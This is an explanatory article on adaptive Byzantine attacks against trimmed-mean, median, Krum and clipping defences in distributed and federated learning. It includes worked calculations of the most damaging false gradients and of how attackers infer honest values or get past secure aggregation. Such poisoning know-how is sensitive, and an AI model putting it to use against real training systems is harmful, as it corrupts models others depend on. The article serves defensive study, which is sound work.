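# Adaptive Byzantine attacks on trimming defences in distributed learning

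## What is distributed learning with Byzantine participants, and what does trimming do?

In distributed learning, many computers train one machine-learning model together. Each holds some of the data and sends the others numbers computed from it. The computers may be data-centre processors, phones, hospital servers or sensors. Honest participants follow the prescribed algorithm, while a Byzantine participant may send any message, either because it is faulty or because someone has taken it over. Nobody can tell in advance which participants are Byzantine, so whoever receives the messages needs a way to combine them that a few bad ones cannot ruin. A common method is trimming, which discards the most extreme messages and averages the rest.

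Nearly all of this training uses gradient descent. A loss function measures how badly the model does with given parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and the gradient is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The algorithm computes the gradient, takes a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats from the new point.

### With a server, and without one

Where there is a central server, training runs in rounds. The server sends the current parameters to every worker, each worker computes a gradient on its own data and sends it back, and the server combines the gradients and takes the step. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, write this as

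x(t+1) = x(t) − γ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

where Vᵢ is the gradient from worker i, γ is the step size, and F is the aggregation rule, the formula that turns n messages into one estimate. In ordinary training F is just the average.

Without a server, agents sit on a network and exchange messages only with their neighbours. Engineers build systems this way to avoid a single point of failure, or because they have no choice (a sensor's radio may reach only the sensors nearby). Each agent keeps its own copy of the model. In every round it sends its parameters to its neighbours, averages what it receives with what it already has, and also takes a gradient step on its own data. The averaging part is called gossip, and He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, write it as

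xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Agent i's weights Wᵢⱼ add up to one and are zero for agents that are not its neighbours. Repeated gossip brings all agents to the average of their starting values if everyone is honest, the network is connected, and the weights are symmetric.

A Byzantine agent on a network has more options than a Byzantine worker that reports to a server, because the agent has several receivers and can send each of them something different. For this reason, He and colleagues measure an attacker's influence by the weight that honest agents give to its messages rather than by the share of agents that are Byzantine. One well-placed Byzantine agent can have more influence than many at the edge of the network.

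(The vocabulary is a mess. Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, reserve "distributed" for systems with a server and "decentralized" for those without, and they warn that some authors use the two words interchangeably and others swap them.)

### Where the word "Byzantine" comes from

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes an army camped around an enemy city. Its generals must agree on one plan by messenger, but some of them are traitors, who can tell one general to attack and another to retreat. If senders fully control what their messages contain, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only when they make up more than two-thirds of the total, so a single traitor among three generals defeats every method. The generals stand for computer components, and a component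 that keeps running but gives conflicting information to different parts of the system is a much worse problem than one that stops working.

Lamport later recalled that he originally made the generals Albanian because he thought no Albanians would be around to object. His colleague Jack Goldberg knew that Albanians also lived outside Albania and suggested another name.

The 1982 solution has each lieutenant pass on what he heard, so that all the loyal ones end up with the same list of values. They then take the majority value, or the median if the values have an order. In gossip, agents skip this relaying and each averages the values it received, so two honest agents may be using different values from the same neighbour.

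### One liar and the plain mean

Suppose seven honest workers send gradients of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 for a single parameter, so the mean is 4. If two attackers join and both send 1000, the mean of the nine values rises to 225.3, more than thirty times the largest honest value.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single Byzantine worker can make the server output any vector it chooses, whether the server takes the average or any other weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights. The attacker works out what the honest workers contribute and sends the value that moves the result to its target. With one attacker beside the seven honest workers, whose values sum to 28, and a target of 50, the attacker sends 8 × 50 − 28 = 372. Yang and colleagues point out that such messages tend to be large and therefore easy to notice, but the size depends on the target, and a target of 5 requires a message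 of only 12.

Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, showed that one agent on a network can draw all the honest agents to a value of its choice, without any calculation, by sending that value forever. The result holds when there is a path from the attacker to every honest agent and the gradient steps shrink towards zero. Averaging keeps moving the honest agents towards the attacker's value, which never changes, and their gradient steps become too small to pull them back.

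Robustness alone is easy to achieve. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) observes that a server which always outputs zero cannot be influenced by Byzantine participants, but it also learns nothing. A useful aggregation rule has to stay close to the average of the honest messages and ignore the rest, without knowing which messages are which.

### The trimmed mean

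Yin and colleagues define the trimmed mean one coordinate at a time. Suppose that m workers each send a vector, and choose a fraction β of at least 0 and less than 1/2. For coordinate k, sort the m numbers that arrived, remove the largest βm and the smallest βm, and call the remaining set Uₖ. The k-th coordinate of the result is

gₖ = (sum of the numbers in Uₖ) / ((1 − 2β)m)

which is simply the average of what remains. The number removed from each side, b = βm, is the trimming budget. The operator sets it to the number of Byzantine workers that the system ought to survive, which in practice means guessing an upper bound.

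With b = 2, trimming removes 1 and 2 from the bottom of the nine numbers above and both 1000s from the top. That leaves 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, with a mean of 5. The result would be the same if the attackers had sent a billion instead of 1000. But it is still higher than the honest mean of 4, because the rule cuts both ends equally and so removes two honest low values along with the two false high ones. A more careful attacker exploits this remaining error.

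If at most b workers are Byzantine, every value that survives trimming lies within the range of the honest values. Suppose a Byzantine worker sends a number larger than every honest one. For that number to survive, the rule must first have cut b others at least as large, which must also have come from Byzantine workers. That would require b + 1 Byzantine workers, more than the assumed maximum, and the same reasoning rules out numbers smaller than every honest one. The argument applies to each coordinate separately. The rule may cut a worker's third number and keep its fourth, so the resulting vector may be one that no worker sent.

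### Trimming on a network

Unlike the server, an agent on a network knows that one value is honest, its own. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) builds its rule, W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced), around that value. Each agent sorts its neighbours' values. From those strictly above its own value, it removes the b largest, or all of them if there are fewer than b. It does the same with the smallest values below its own. Then it takes a weighted average of the remaining values and its own. Sundaram and Gharesifard use the same filter and then add a gradient step, for agents that each hold a single number.

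Suppose each of the nine values is held by one agent on a network where every agent receives all the others' values, with b = 2 and equal weights. The agent holding 4 discards 1, 2 and both 1000s and moves to 5, just as the server did. The agent holding 1 has no neighbour with a smaller value, so it discards only the 1000s and moves to 4, the true mean.

Older rules of this family cut a fixed number of values from each end, regardless of the receiver's own value. LeBlanc and colleagues object that an agent may then discard its own value, the one input it can trust. An earlier conference paper, Sundaram and Gharesifard's *Consensus-Based Distributed Optimization with Malicious Nodes*, has the agent always keep its own value but cut the b highest and b lowest of its neighbours' values, however they compare with its own. The agent holding 1 then also discards 2 and 3, and moves to 4.6. "Trimming"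 on a network therefore covers several slightly different rules, and an attack computed for one may not be the best attack on another.

### The other rules

The **coordinate-wise median** takes the middle value in each coordinate. This is the same as trimming until only one or two values are left. The **geometric median** is the point in space with the smallest total distance to all the messages, where each message is also treated as a point.

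**Krum**, from Blanchard and colleagues, selects the message with the lowest score, where a message's score is the sum of its squared distances to its n − b − 2 nearest neighbours. **Multi-Krum** averages the m messages with the lowest scores. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), who gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, report in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that practitioners tend to prefer it to Krum. **Bulyan** applies Krum or a similar rule repeatedly to select n − 2b messages, then cuts extreme values in each coordinate until n − 4b remain, and averages those.

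Selecting a message from the middle can give an inaccurate estimate of the mean even when every participant is honest. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives the example of an odd number of honest values, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1, however many values there are.

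**Clipping** discards nothing and limits how far any one message can pull. In the version by He and colleagues, agent i takes the difference between each neighbour's model and its own, shortens that difference to length τ if it is longer, and averages:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (xᵢ(t) + clip(xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t), τ)), with clip(z, τ) = min(1, τ/‖z‖) · z

Karimireddy and colleagues had earlier proposed centred clipping, a related method for servers. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) describes the method of He and colleagues as very sensitive to the radius τ, and objects that their formula for τ depends on knowing which agents are honest.

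**Distance-based trimming** drops the b messages farthest from a reference point, often the receiver's own value, and averages the rest. The dropped messages may all lie on the same side of the reference point, and there are only b of them, whereas the trimmed mean removes 2b numbers per coordinate. Bareilles and colleagues use the same operation in Multi-Krum, which scores each message using only the n − b messages closest to it.

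On the nine values (1 to 7, plus two messages of 1000) the rules give these estimates, with b = 2 wherever a rule needs it:

| Rule | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Plain mean | 225.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 5 |
| Median | 5 |
| Krum | 3, 4 or 5 (their scores tie) |
| Multi-Krum, averaging seven messages | 4 |
| Clipping with τ = 3 and equal weights, for an agent holding 4 | 4.7 |
| Distance-based trimming, for an agent holding 4 | 4 |

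Every method except the plain mean withstands this attack. The ranking is only weak evidence of how the methods compare, because 1000 is about the easiest malicious message to defend against.

### Why the attacker can compute the answer first

An attacker rarely has to guess the rule. On a network, every agent runs it, so whoever takes over one device probably gets the code too. Researchers publish their rules and often the software, as Karimireddy and colleagues did. Theoretical work also assumes the rule is public. Yin and colleagues allow the Byzantine machines complete knowledge of the learning algorithm, and Blanchard and colleagues also let them see the honest workers' vectors, though how realistic that is depends on the system. An operator could try to keep the trimming budget b secret, but b is a whole number smaller than half the number of participants, so there aren't many values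 to try.

The rules are also mostly deterministic. Sorting, cutting and averaging involve no chance, and even Krum settles ties by a fixed convention, choosing the worker with the smallest identifier. Determinism is desirable because the same inputs then lead to the same result, which is why Lamport and colleagues had all loyal generals combine their reports by the same method. The randomness in training comes mostly from the random samples of data on which honest workers compute their gradients. An attacker who knows those gradients, or can estimate them well, can quickly calculate the server's response to any set of false messages. For example, someone who knows the seven honest values can calculate that a pair of 1000s produces 5 before sending anything, try other pairs the same way, and send whichever does the most damage.

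## What is an adaptive attacker assumed to know and control?

To work out the most harmful pair of messages against the seven honest workers, an attacker must know the rule, have the seven workers' numbers before their own messages are due, and control two workers at once. A threat model lists such assumptions about what the attacker knows and controls.

Theoretical papers usually assume that the attacker knows almost everything. *A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning* (Mitra, Richards and Sundaram, 2019) studies agents on a network who try to find out which of several hypotheses is true. The Byzantine agents have "complete knowledge of the observation model, the network model, the algorithms being used". They also know what the agents send each other and which hypothesis is true. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed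 Learning* (Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, 2026) studies workers that report to a server. It assumes that the Byzantine workers "collude seamlessly", know the server's algorithm, and observe every message between the server and the honest workers throughout training.

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, apply the assumption to actions instead of messages. A central planner announces what each member of a team should do next. A hidden group of Byzantine agents sees the whole plan and can then "overwrite its own coordinates of the team's planned joint action". Filtering messages does not help here, because the harm comes from the agents' actions.

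### What the attacker knows

**The rule and its trimming budget** are the least controversial items, and even critics of the usual threat model tend to grant them.

Knowledge of **the network** matters only where there is no server. *A Dynamically Weighted ADMM Framework for Byzantine Resilience* (Vijay, Pant and colleagues, 2025) assumes that Byzantine nodes know the whole network. A Byzantine node that knows only its own neighbours can predict what they will do with a false value, but not how the effect will spread beyond them.

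**The honest values of the current round** determine where trimming makes its cuts. The attacker must see them before sending its own values, and cryptographers call such an attacker "rushing". *Settling The Round Complexity of Byzantine Agreement Against a Full-Information, Adaptive Adversary* (Efron, 2026) describes the order of events for Byzantine agreement. In each round the honest parties prepare their messages, the attacker reads them and writes the corrupt parties' messages, and then the network delivers all the messages at once. Efron's attacker has full information, meaning it sees every channel and every party's internal state. Other work assumes private channels, which the attacker cannot read, or a "late" attacker whose view is some number of rounds out of date.

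An attacker who has **the honest agents' data** can compute their gradients without intercepting anything. The result is only an estimate if the agents pick a random sample of their data in each round, as they usually do. A weaker and more common assumption is that the attacker has only the data on the corrupted machines and treats it as a sample of the rest.

**The defence's random choices** are the only thing a full-information attacker might not know. Efron's attacker sees every coin flip through the current round, but not honest parties' future flips. So a defence can hide something from this attacker only by making a random choice after the messages have been sent.

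### What the attacker controls

The models offset all this knowledge by limiting the number of Byzantine agents. "In return for allowing such worst-case adversarial behavior", Mitra and colleagues allow at most b Byzantine agents among the neighbours of any honest agent. Gupta and colleagues allow at most b among all n workers.

The neighbourhood limit can permit far more Byzantine agents in total. On a ring of 99 agents, where each hears only from the two beside it, every third agent could be Byzantine, 33 in all, and no honest agent would have more than one Byzantine neighbour. (A ring is too sparse for trimming. In the rule of Mitra and colleagues, an agent with fewer than 2b + 1 neighbours ignores them all and relies on its own observations.)

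Most models also let the Byzantine agents **collude**, meaning that they pool what they know and choose their messages together. *XFED* (2026), a study of attacks on server-based training, drops this assumption. Each compromised machine creates its own false update without contacting the others, as machines infected separately by malware might. Machines that run the same attack program on similar data may still send similar messages, so their attacks can be coordinated without communication.

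Vijay and colleagues distinguish a Byzantine node from an ordinary adversarial one by its ability to send **different messages to different receivers**. They cite a result that a consensus algorithm can tolerate up to half of the nodes being adversarial, but no more than a third being Byzantine. An agent whose radio can only broadcast may be unable to send different messages to different receivers.

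Finally, an attacker may **corrupt a link** instead of an agent, altering the messages on it even though the agents at both ends follow the algorithm. Efron rules this out by assuming authenticated channels, so the attacker can read what honest parties send each other but cannot alter it. Suppose that ten agents all hear from one another, and that an attacker falsifies one incoming link for each of them, every time from a different sender. Each of the ten agents then appears Byzantine to one receiver, so a limit on the total number of Byzantine agents is useless. But each receiver gets only one false value, so a trimming budget of 1 still keeps that round's estimates within the range of the true values.

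### Three meanings of "adaptive"

Authors use the word "adaptive" for three abilities that do not have to go together.

An attack may be **fitted to the rule**. *MixTailor* (Ramezani-Kebrya, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) calls this a tailored attack and defines one version exactly. Let g be the estimate the server would compute if every worker were honest. The Byzantine workers look for messages that make the rule return −λg, with λ as large as possible, so that the server steps uphill on the loss. To solve this exactly, they must know all the honest gradients as well as the rule. But an attacker could also study the rule once, pick a constant offset that the rule fails to remove, and send that offset every round. This attack would be fitted to the rule but would still be a fixed-bias attack.

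An attacker may **respond to the current state** by computing new messages each round from what the honest agents have just sent. Sun and Wang's attackers do this when they wait for the plan before overwriting it.

"Adaptive" may also mean that the attacker **chooses whom to corrupt as the run proceeds**. This is the standard meaning in cryptography, where a "static" attacker has to choose before the start. *Active Secure Neighbor Selection in Multi-Agent Systems with Byzantine Attacks* (2025) simulates ten agents and moves the attack to agents 1 and 9 at step 120. The normal agents then rebuild the communication links among themselves. Gupta and colleagues, like Sun and Wang, keep the corrupted set fixed but hide it from the defender.

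The freedom to choose late can be worth a great deal. Efron compares randomised agreement protocols by the number of rounds they need on average. Against a static attacker who controls somewhat less than a third of the n parties, a known protocol needs a number of rounds proportional to log n. Efron proved that against an adaptive, rushing attacker with full information, who can corrupt t parties, every protocol needs at least on the order of

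t² / (n log(n + 1))

rounds in the worst case. If t is a quarter of n, this grows almost as fast as n itself.

These results are about exact agreement on a single bit, so the numbers do not transfer to averaging, though the reason behind them may. Efron notes that static and adaptive attackers do not differ when the protocol is deterministic, because an attacker who can predict the whole run gains nothing by waiting to choose. Trimming is deterministic, but honest workers sample their data at random, so an attacker who could see the samples before choosing might gain something.

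An adaptive attack on trimming usually means one where the attacker has only the first two abilities. The attacker knows the rule and computes new messages from the current honest values, but the set of Byzantine agents stays the same.

### Why assume so much?

One reason for assuming an omniscient attacker is the form of the theorems. Gupta and colleagues call an aggregation rule robust if its error stays within a certain bound for any n vectors, whichever n − b of them are honest. This definition doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the other b vectors, so the same bound holds against an omniscient attacker and an ignorant one who happens to send the worst vectors. A theorem about a less informed attacker would have to specify what that attacker doesn't know, and its guarantee would no longer hold once the attacker found out.

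Watching the system run is a poor substitute for such a theorem, because an attacker who is holding back can look the same as one who has nothing more to use. Sun and Wang constructed two one-step problems in which a possible attack produces exactly the same public record. In at least one of them, the learner's loss relative to the best worst-case policy grows in proportion to the number of episodes, while its loss against the actual attack is zero.

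The other reason is Kerckhoffs's principle. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy has everything except the key. An organisation can change a key in minutes, much faster than it can replace a leaked design. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues apply the same reasoning to aggregation, arguing that it is unrealistic to expect an attacker to commit to a method in advance, because the attacker will eventually learn the aggregation rule and adjust.

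(The trimmed mean has no key, of course. Once the rule and the budget are known there is nothing left to protect.)

Kerckhoffs's principle supports assuming that the attacker knows the defence's rule, but not that they know the honest workers' current gradients, which are more like the contents of a letter than the design of a cipher. A Byzantine agent on a network receives its neighbours' values by taking part, whereas a worker that reports to a server receives only the model and has to intercept or estimate everything else. Encryption could keep the traffic private, but Efron reports renewed interest in full-information models because quantum computers and side-channel attacks (which read secrets from a device's timing or power use, for example) threaten the cryptography.

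Assuming too capable an attacker can also change which defence looks best, and so lead a designer to reject one that would have worked. Take a team of two agents, one honest and one Byzantine, who earn a point whenever they both go left or both go right. If the Byzantine agent sees the plan first, it always goes the other way and the team earns nothing, even if the plan was chosen by a coin toss. If it has to choose without seeing the plan, a coin toss earns the team a point half the time, while any predictable plan still earns nothing. Sun and Wang proved more generally that some deterministic policy is as good as any other policy against an attacker who sees the plan, but that randomising can be essential against one who doesn't.

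### The objection from deployed systems

The best-known attack on these assumptions concerns federated learning, in which a server trains a model on data that stays on people's phones or inside separate organisations, called clients. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that the literature had been testing defences against attackers who could hardly exist. (Two of the four, Peter Kairouz and Daniel Ramage, worked at Google, which trains its phone keyboard this way. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy published *Back to the Drawing Board* in 2022.)

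Researchers have sorted attackers who want to lower a model's general accuracy by whether they alter the updates themselves or only the data from which a client computes them, whether they can see the model, and whether they act once or in every round. They considered only two of the eight combinations realistic. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts some clients' data once, before training, and never sees the model. In model poisoning, the attacker breaks into devices, sees the model whenever the server picks one of those devices, and adjusts the false updates as training goes on. This second attacker is adaptive in the usual sense, but doesn't have the honest clients' data.

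Researchers disagree mostly about how many clients an adaptive attacker can control. Earlier work on attacks and defences assumed 20% to 50%. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical limit at 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Google's keyboard had about a billion installations, so controlling a quarter of its clients would take 250 million phones. At the roughly $25 they assume for a cheap phone, the hardware would cost over $6 billion, compared with $2.5 million for 0.01% of clients. The attacker would also need engineers to keep up with changes in the app, and those engineers could make money more directly by stealing passwords. An insider at the app's maker might control a large share of clients, but would then probably control the server as well.

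They tested attacks on three datasets: FEMNIST (handwritten characters), CIFAR10 (small photographs) and Purchase (shopping records). There were between 1,000 and 34,000 clients, and the server picked 25 to 50 of them in each round. With plain averaging, model poisoning by 0.01% of clients reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on Purchase. For FEMNIST, they report a fall from 83.4% to 73.4% in their introduction but a loss of only about 2 points in their results section. With trimmed mean, Multi-Krum or norm-bounding (which shortens any update longer than a set length), the attacks reduced accuracy by at most 1 point at the realistic percentages. Trimmed mean and Multi-Krum also lost no accuracy over 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised.

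Most of this protection comes from the server's random choice of clients. If 0.01% of clients are compromised and the server picks 50 per round, a compromised client takes part in about one round in 200. Blanchard and colleagues' proof that one worker can control a plain average still applies to that round, but the other 199 involve only honest clients. The measure of damage also favours the defence. Shejwalkar and colleagues compare the best accuracy the model reached in any round, with and without the attack, so an attack that ruined the model after its peak would barely affect the result.

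Shejwalkar and colleagues assume an attacker who, following Kerckhoffs's principle, knows the aggregation rule and even the exact length above which norm-bounding shortens an update. The compromised clients also pool their data. The low losses they report therefore don't depend on an ignorant attacker, but they show little about what happens when the attacker holds a large share of the clients. A large share is easy to get in a small system, where capturing one robot in a team of ten gives the attacker 10%. When Shejwalkar and colleagues raised the share to 10%, attacks on FEMNIST did more harm to the trimmed mean than to norm-bounding. They did not test model poisoning for training among at most a hundred banks or hospitals, where every client takes part in every round. They judged it unlikely there because contracts bind the clients and professionals maintain their software.

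Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) renewed the objection in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* and added a practical argument against assuming that the attacker sends its updates last. To use the honest clients' updates, a malicious client has to wait for the slowest of them, and then risks missing the deadline for its own. They also object to experiments in which a fixed number of attackers takes part in every round. They calculate that if the server picks 10 clients out of 100, an attacker must compromise 71 clients to have a 99% chance of controlling at least 4 of the 10.

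Another of their examples understates how often an attacker with several clients can take part in successive rounds. They put the chance of attacking five rounds in a row at 0.001% when the server picks a tenth of the clients each time, but that is the chance for one particular client. An attacker who controls 10 of 100 clients has at least one of them picked in a given round about 67% of the time, and in all of five successive rounds about 13% of the time.

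Chen and colleagues recommend testing with 1% to 10% of clients malicious, which is at least ten times what Shejwalkar and colleagues thought realistic. The measurements Chen and colleagues published cover only backdoor attacks, which teach the model to misbehave on chosen inputs, and only against plain averaging. These attacks became less reliable under realistic conditions, though several still worked well on images and text. Chen and colleagues left out their results for attacks on overall accuracy as incomplete, so the 2026 update's argument about trimming is not yet backed by measurements. Their survey of 14 software platforms may matter more in practice, because only three list a robust aggregation rule among their protections, in each case Krum or Bulyan, and an attacker facing one of the others may have no rule to adapt to.

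Attack designers have responded by dropping the contested assumptions. *XFED* does not assume that attackers collude. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) distinguishes attacks that need honest clients' information from those that don't, and tests both against the trimmed mean with one fake client for every five genuine ones. An attacker registers fake clients instead of breaking into real devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues had already answered that an operator with many fake accounts should fix its account security before deploying federated learning. That advice is sound, but it relies on another defence that may also fail.

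### What secrecy, randomness and encryption hide

An attacker who can experiment can soon work out a **secret rule**. Workers receive the new model after every round, so the attacker can subtract it from the old one and divide by the step size to recover the estimate that the server used. An attacker who knows the seven honest values and sends two messages of 1000 will recover an estimate of 225.3 if the server uses the plain mean, 5 if it uses the trimmed mean or the median, and 4 if it uses Multi-Krum.

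A **randomised rule** does better. In MixTailor, the server keeps a pool of aggregation rules and draws one at random in each round, after the updates have arrived. This timing is essential because the attacker may know the whole pool and every honest gradient, but must not know the draw when choosing its updates. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues report accuracy within 2% of an omniscient reference model on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm also uses randomness, to decide which coordinates the workers should send, but it isn't meant to hide the choice from Byzantine workers, and the server announces it to everyone beforehand.

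Randomising the rule helps only to the extent that different rules require different attacks. Suppose the pool consists of the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, and both attackers send 7, the largest honest value, instead of 1000. The trimmed mean is again 5. Multi-Krum now discards the honest 1 and 2 and averages 3, 4, 5, 6 and three 7s, which gives 5.57. Both results are above the honest mean of 4, so the attacker can do harm with the same message without knowing which rule the server will draw.

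**Encrypted aggregation**, usually called secure aggregation, lets a server compute the sum or average of the clients' updates without seeing any single one. It was designed to protect clients from the server, but it also stops an eavesdropper from reading individual honest gradients, which makes the omniscient attacker less plausible. However, the server can't sort or trim the updates, because it sees only their sum and the Byzantine messages are hidden too.

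It doesn't conceal the sum either, and a group of Byzantine workers can subtract its own contributions from that. If nine workers' values add up to 2028 and two Byzantine workers sent 1000 each, those two can work out that the other seven sent 28 in total, or 4 on average. They learn this a round late, but that may be soon enough for an attacker who needs only a rough idea of the honest average.

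Participants can also compute a trimmed mean privately. *When Is Distributed Nonlinear Aggregation Private?* (2026) subtracts the b largest and b smallest values from the total and divides by n − 2b. For the nine values, this gives (2028 − 1 − 2 − 1000 − 1000) / 5 = 5. The method restores the defence but reveals the average and the extreme values. An attacker who sees them learns the honest average, as before, and also the two lowest honest values, 1 and 2.

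## How far can an attacker move an estimate that is trimmed?

If the seven honest values are 1 to 7 and two attackers each send 1000, the trimmed mean is 5, one above the honest mean. No other pair of messages from the attackers would raise it further, and none would bring it below 3. These limits apply to one number, one receiver and one round.

### The range, and why pushing harder stops helping

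With at most b attackers, every value left after trimming lies within the honest range, so the estimate must stay between 1 and 7. The limits of 3 and 5 are much tighter, and proving them requires looking more closely at the sorted list.

Let h(i) be the i-th smallest of m honest values. Add b attackers and let s(i) be the i-th smallest of all m + b messages. Trimming keeps positions b + 1 to m of the sorted list, and for each of those positions

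h(i − b) ≤ s(i) ≤ h(i)

The right-hand side holds because the i smallest honest values are all no larger than h(i), so at least i messages are no larger than h(i). For the left-hand side, at most b of the i smallest messages come from attackers. At least i − b of them are therefore honest, and the largest of those is at least h(i − b). Averaging over the positions that survive gives

average of the m − b lowest honest values ≤ trimmed mean ≤ average of the m − b highest honest values

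With the seven values and b = 2, the lower limit is the average of 1 to 5 and the upper limit is the average of 3 to 7.

The trimmed mean also never falls when one of its inputs rises. Raising a message can't increase the number of messages at or below any given level, so each position in the sorted list either keeps its value or gets a higher one. An attacker who wants a high estimate therefore never lowers it by sending a higher number. Once all b attackers send values at or above the honest maximum, raising those values further has no effect, because they already fill the top b places, which the rule trims. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks* and later work build on this fact. *Competitive Advantage Attacks to Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) states it for both directions, saying that the trimmed mean is highest when every attacker sends a value above the largest honest one, and lowest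 when every attacker sends a value below the smallest.

| The two attackers send | Values that survive | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 and 1000 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 |
| 7.1 and 7.1 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 |
| 6.5 and 6.5 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 6.5 | 4.9 |
| 1000 and 5 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 | 4.6 |
| 1000 and −1000 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 |

In the first two rows the server discards both false messages, and the estimate is still as wrong as the attackers can make it. The damage comes from losing the honest 1 and 2 at the other end. In general the largest upward push is

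b / (m − b) × (honest mean − average of the b lowest honest values)

which here is 2/5 × (4 − 1.5) = 1. The attackers' own values don't appear in the formula at all. (The largest downward push is the same expression with the b highest honest values and the sign reversed.)

So removing a high proportion of messages is poor evidence that a trimmed mean is working. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that Byzantine messages inside the accepted range still cause a systematic bias after filtering. The 6.5s are an example, but with the trimmed mean the bias is larger when the false messages are removed than when they are kept.

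### What the attacker has to know

An attacker can probably achieve the largest possible push without seeing the honest values, because it only needs to send numbers above their maximum. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) describes an attacker that estimates the mean and standard deviation of the honest values and sends numbers three to four standard deviations above the mean. If 20 of 100 workers are compromised and the honest values follow a bell curve, a number in that interval exceeds all 80 honest ones with a probability between 0.898 and 0.998. Even a number below the honest maximum can achieve most of the push. In the table, the honest maximum is 7, and sending 6.5 still achieves nine-tenths of the possible push.

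Hitting a chosen target takes more knowledge. Suppose the two attackers want the estimate to be 4.6. If one sends 1000, trimming leaves 3, 4, 5, 6 and the other attacker's value, so the other sends 5 to make the mean 4.6. The attackers can reach any target from 3 to 5 because the trimmed mean changes continuously as their values change. *Competitive Advantage Attacks* gives selfish clients a similar method, in which some send values beyond the honest extreme and the rest adjust theirs.

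The most harmful value can also be an ordinary one. Take five honest workers with values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, one attacker, and b = 1. The honest mean is 2. If the attacker sends 1000, the server cuts it and one of the zeros, and the estimate is 2.5. If the attacker sends 0, the server cuts the honest 10 and one of the zeros, and the estimate is 0, which is four times as far from the honest mean. Nobody could identify the attacker from the messages, because four honest workers also sent 0.

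Sundaram and Gharesifard proved something similar for whole training runs in an earlier conference paper. In their setup, every agent hears every other, and all the honest agents except one dissenter prefer the same value. If an attacker copies the majority, everyone settles on the majority's value and the dissenter has no influence. If the attacker instead always sends a value more extreme than the dissenter's, the attacker's value is trimmed in place of the dissenter's, and the dissenter has some influence on the outcome.

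An attacker can also be seen as reweighting the honest agents. A false value that survives trimming lies between two honest values, so it equals a weighted average of them. The 6.5 in the table, for example, is half of 6 plus half of 7. Writing 6.5 this way makes the estimate a weighted average of honest values only. The weights are zero on 1 and 2, a fifth each on 3, 4 and 5, three-tenths on 6 and a tenth on 7, and the result is still 4.9. In their 2016 paper, Sundaram and Gharesifard used this substitution to remove the attackers from the equations, so they could analyse the honest agents as an ordinary network whose weights keep changing.

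### More attackers than the budget

All of this assumes there are at most b attackers. If the server trims only one value per side and both attackers send 1000, one 1000 remains with 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the estimate is 1027/7, or 146.7. The size of the false values now matters, and if the attackers sent a million instead, the estimate would be almost 143,000. *Robust Distributed Estimation* (2025) accordingly puts the breakdown point of the trimmed mean at about the share of values it trims from each side.

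A larger b protects the estimate against enormous values but makes it slightly less accurate against modest ones. For example, when two attackers both send 7.1, trimming one value per side gives 4.87 and trimming two per side gives 5.

Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, ran into the budget on a realistic task. Four clients stand for aircraft operators. Each has sensor records from 50 simulated jet engines in a NASA dataset, and together they train a small neural network to predict how many cycles an engine has left before it fails. An attacking client computes its honest update and multiplies it by −10. The server trims one value per side in every coordinate, so two of the four values survive. (With four clients this is the same rule as the median.)

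The root-mean-square error was 16.7 cycles without an attack and 25.8 with one attacker. With two attackers it was 84.0, the same as with plain averaging under the same attack, because trimming can leave one attacker's value in the average. Suppose that in one coordinate the honest updates are 1 and 1.2 and the attackers send −10 and −11. The server cuts −11 and 1.2 and averages −10 with 1, so it takes a large step in the wrong direction.

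When two of the four clients attacked, no trimming budget could have helped, because removing two values per side would have left nothing. The repeat with six clients is a better test of trimming. Two clients attacked again, and the trimmed mean, which still removed one value per side, again had an error of 84.0. The median had an error of 37.3. The median of six numbers is the average of the middle two, which is the same as removing two per side, so the two rules differ only in their budget. A sufficient budget prevented a collapse, but the model was still not good, since its error was more than twice the error without an attack.

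These attackers were crude because they always used the same multiplier, never saw the honest clients' data and never coordinated what they sent. The errors also come from the best round of each run, chosen by performance on the test engines, which makes the defences look better than they are. The figure of 84.03 was the same to two decimals in all five runs, which suggests that the model had collapsed to a single useless output and that the figure is more an upper limit on the damage than a measure of it.

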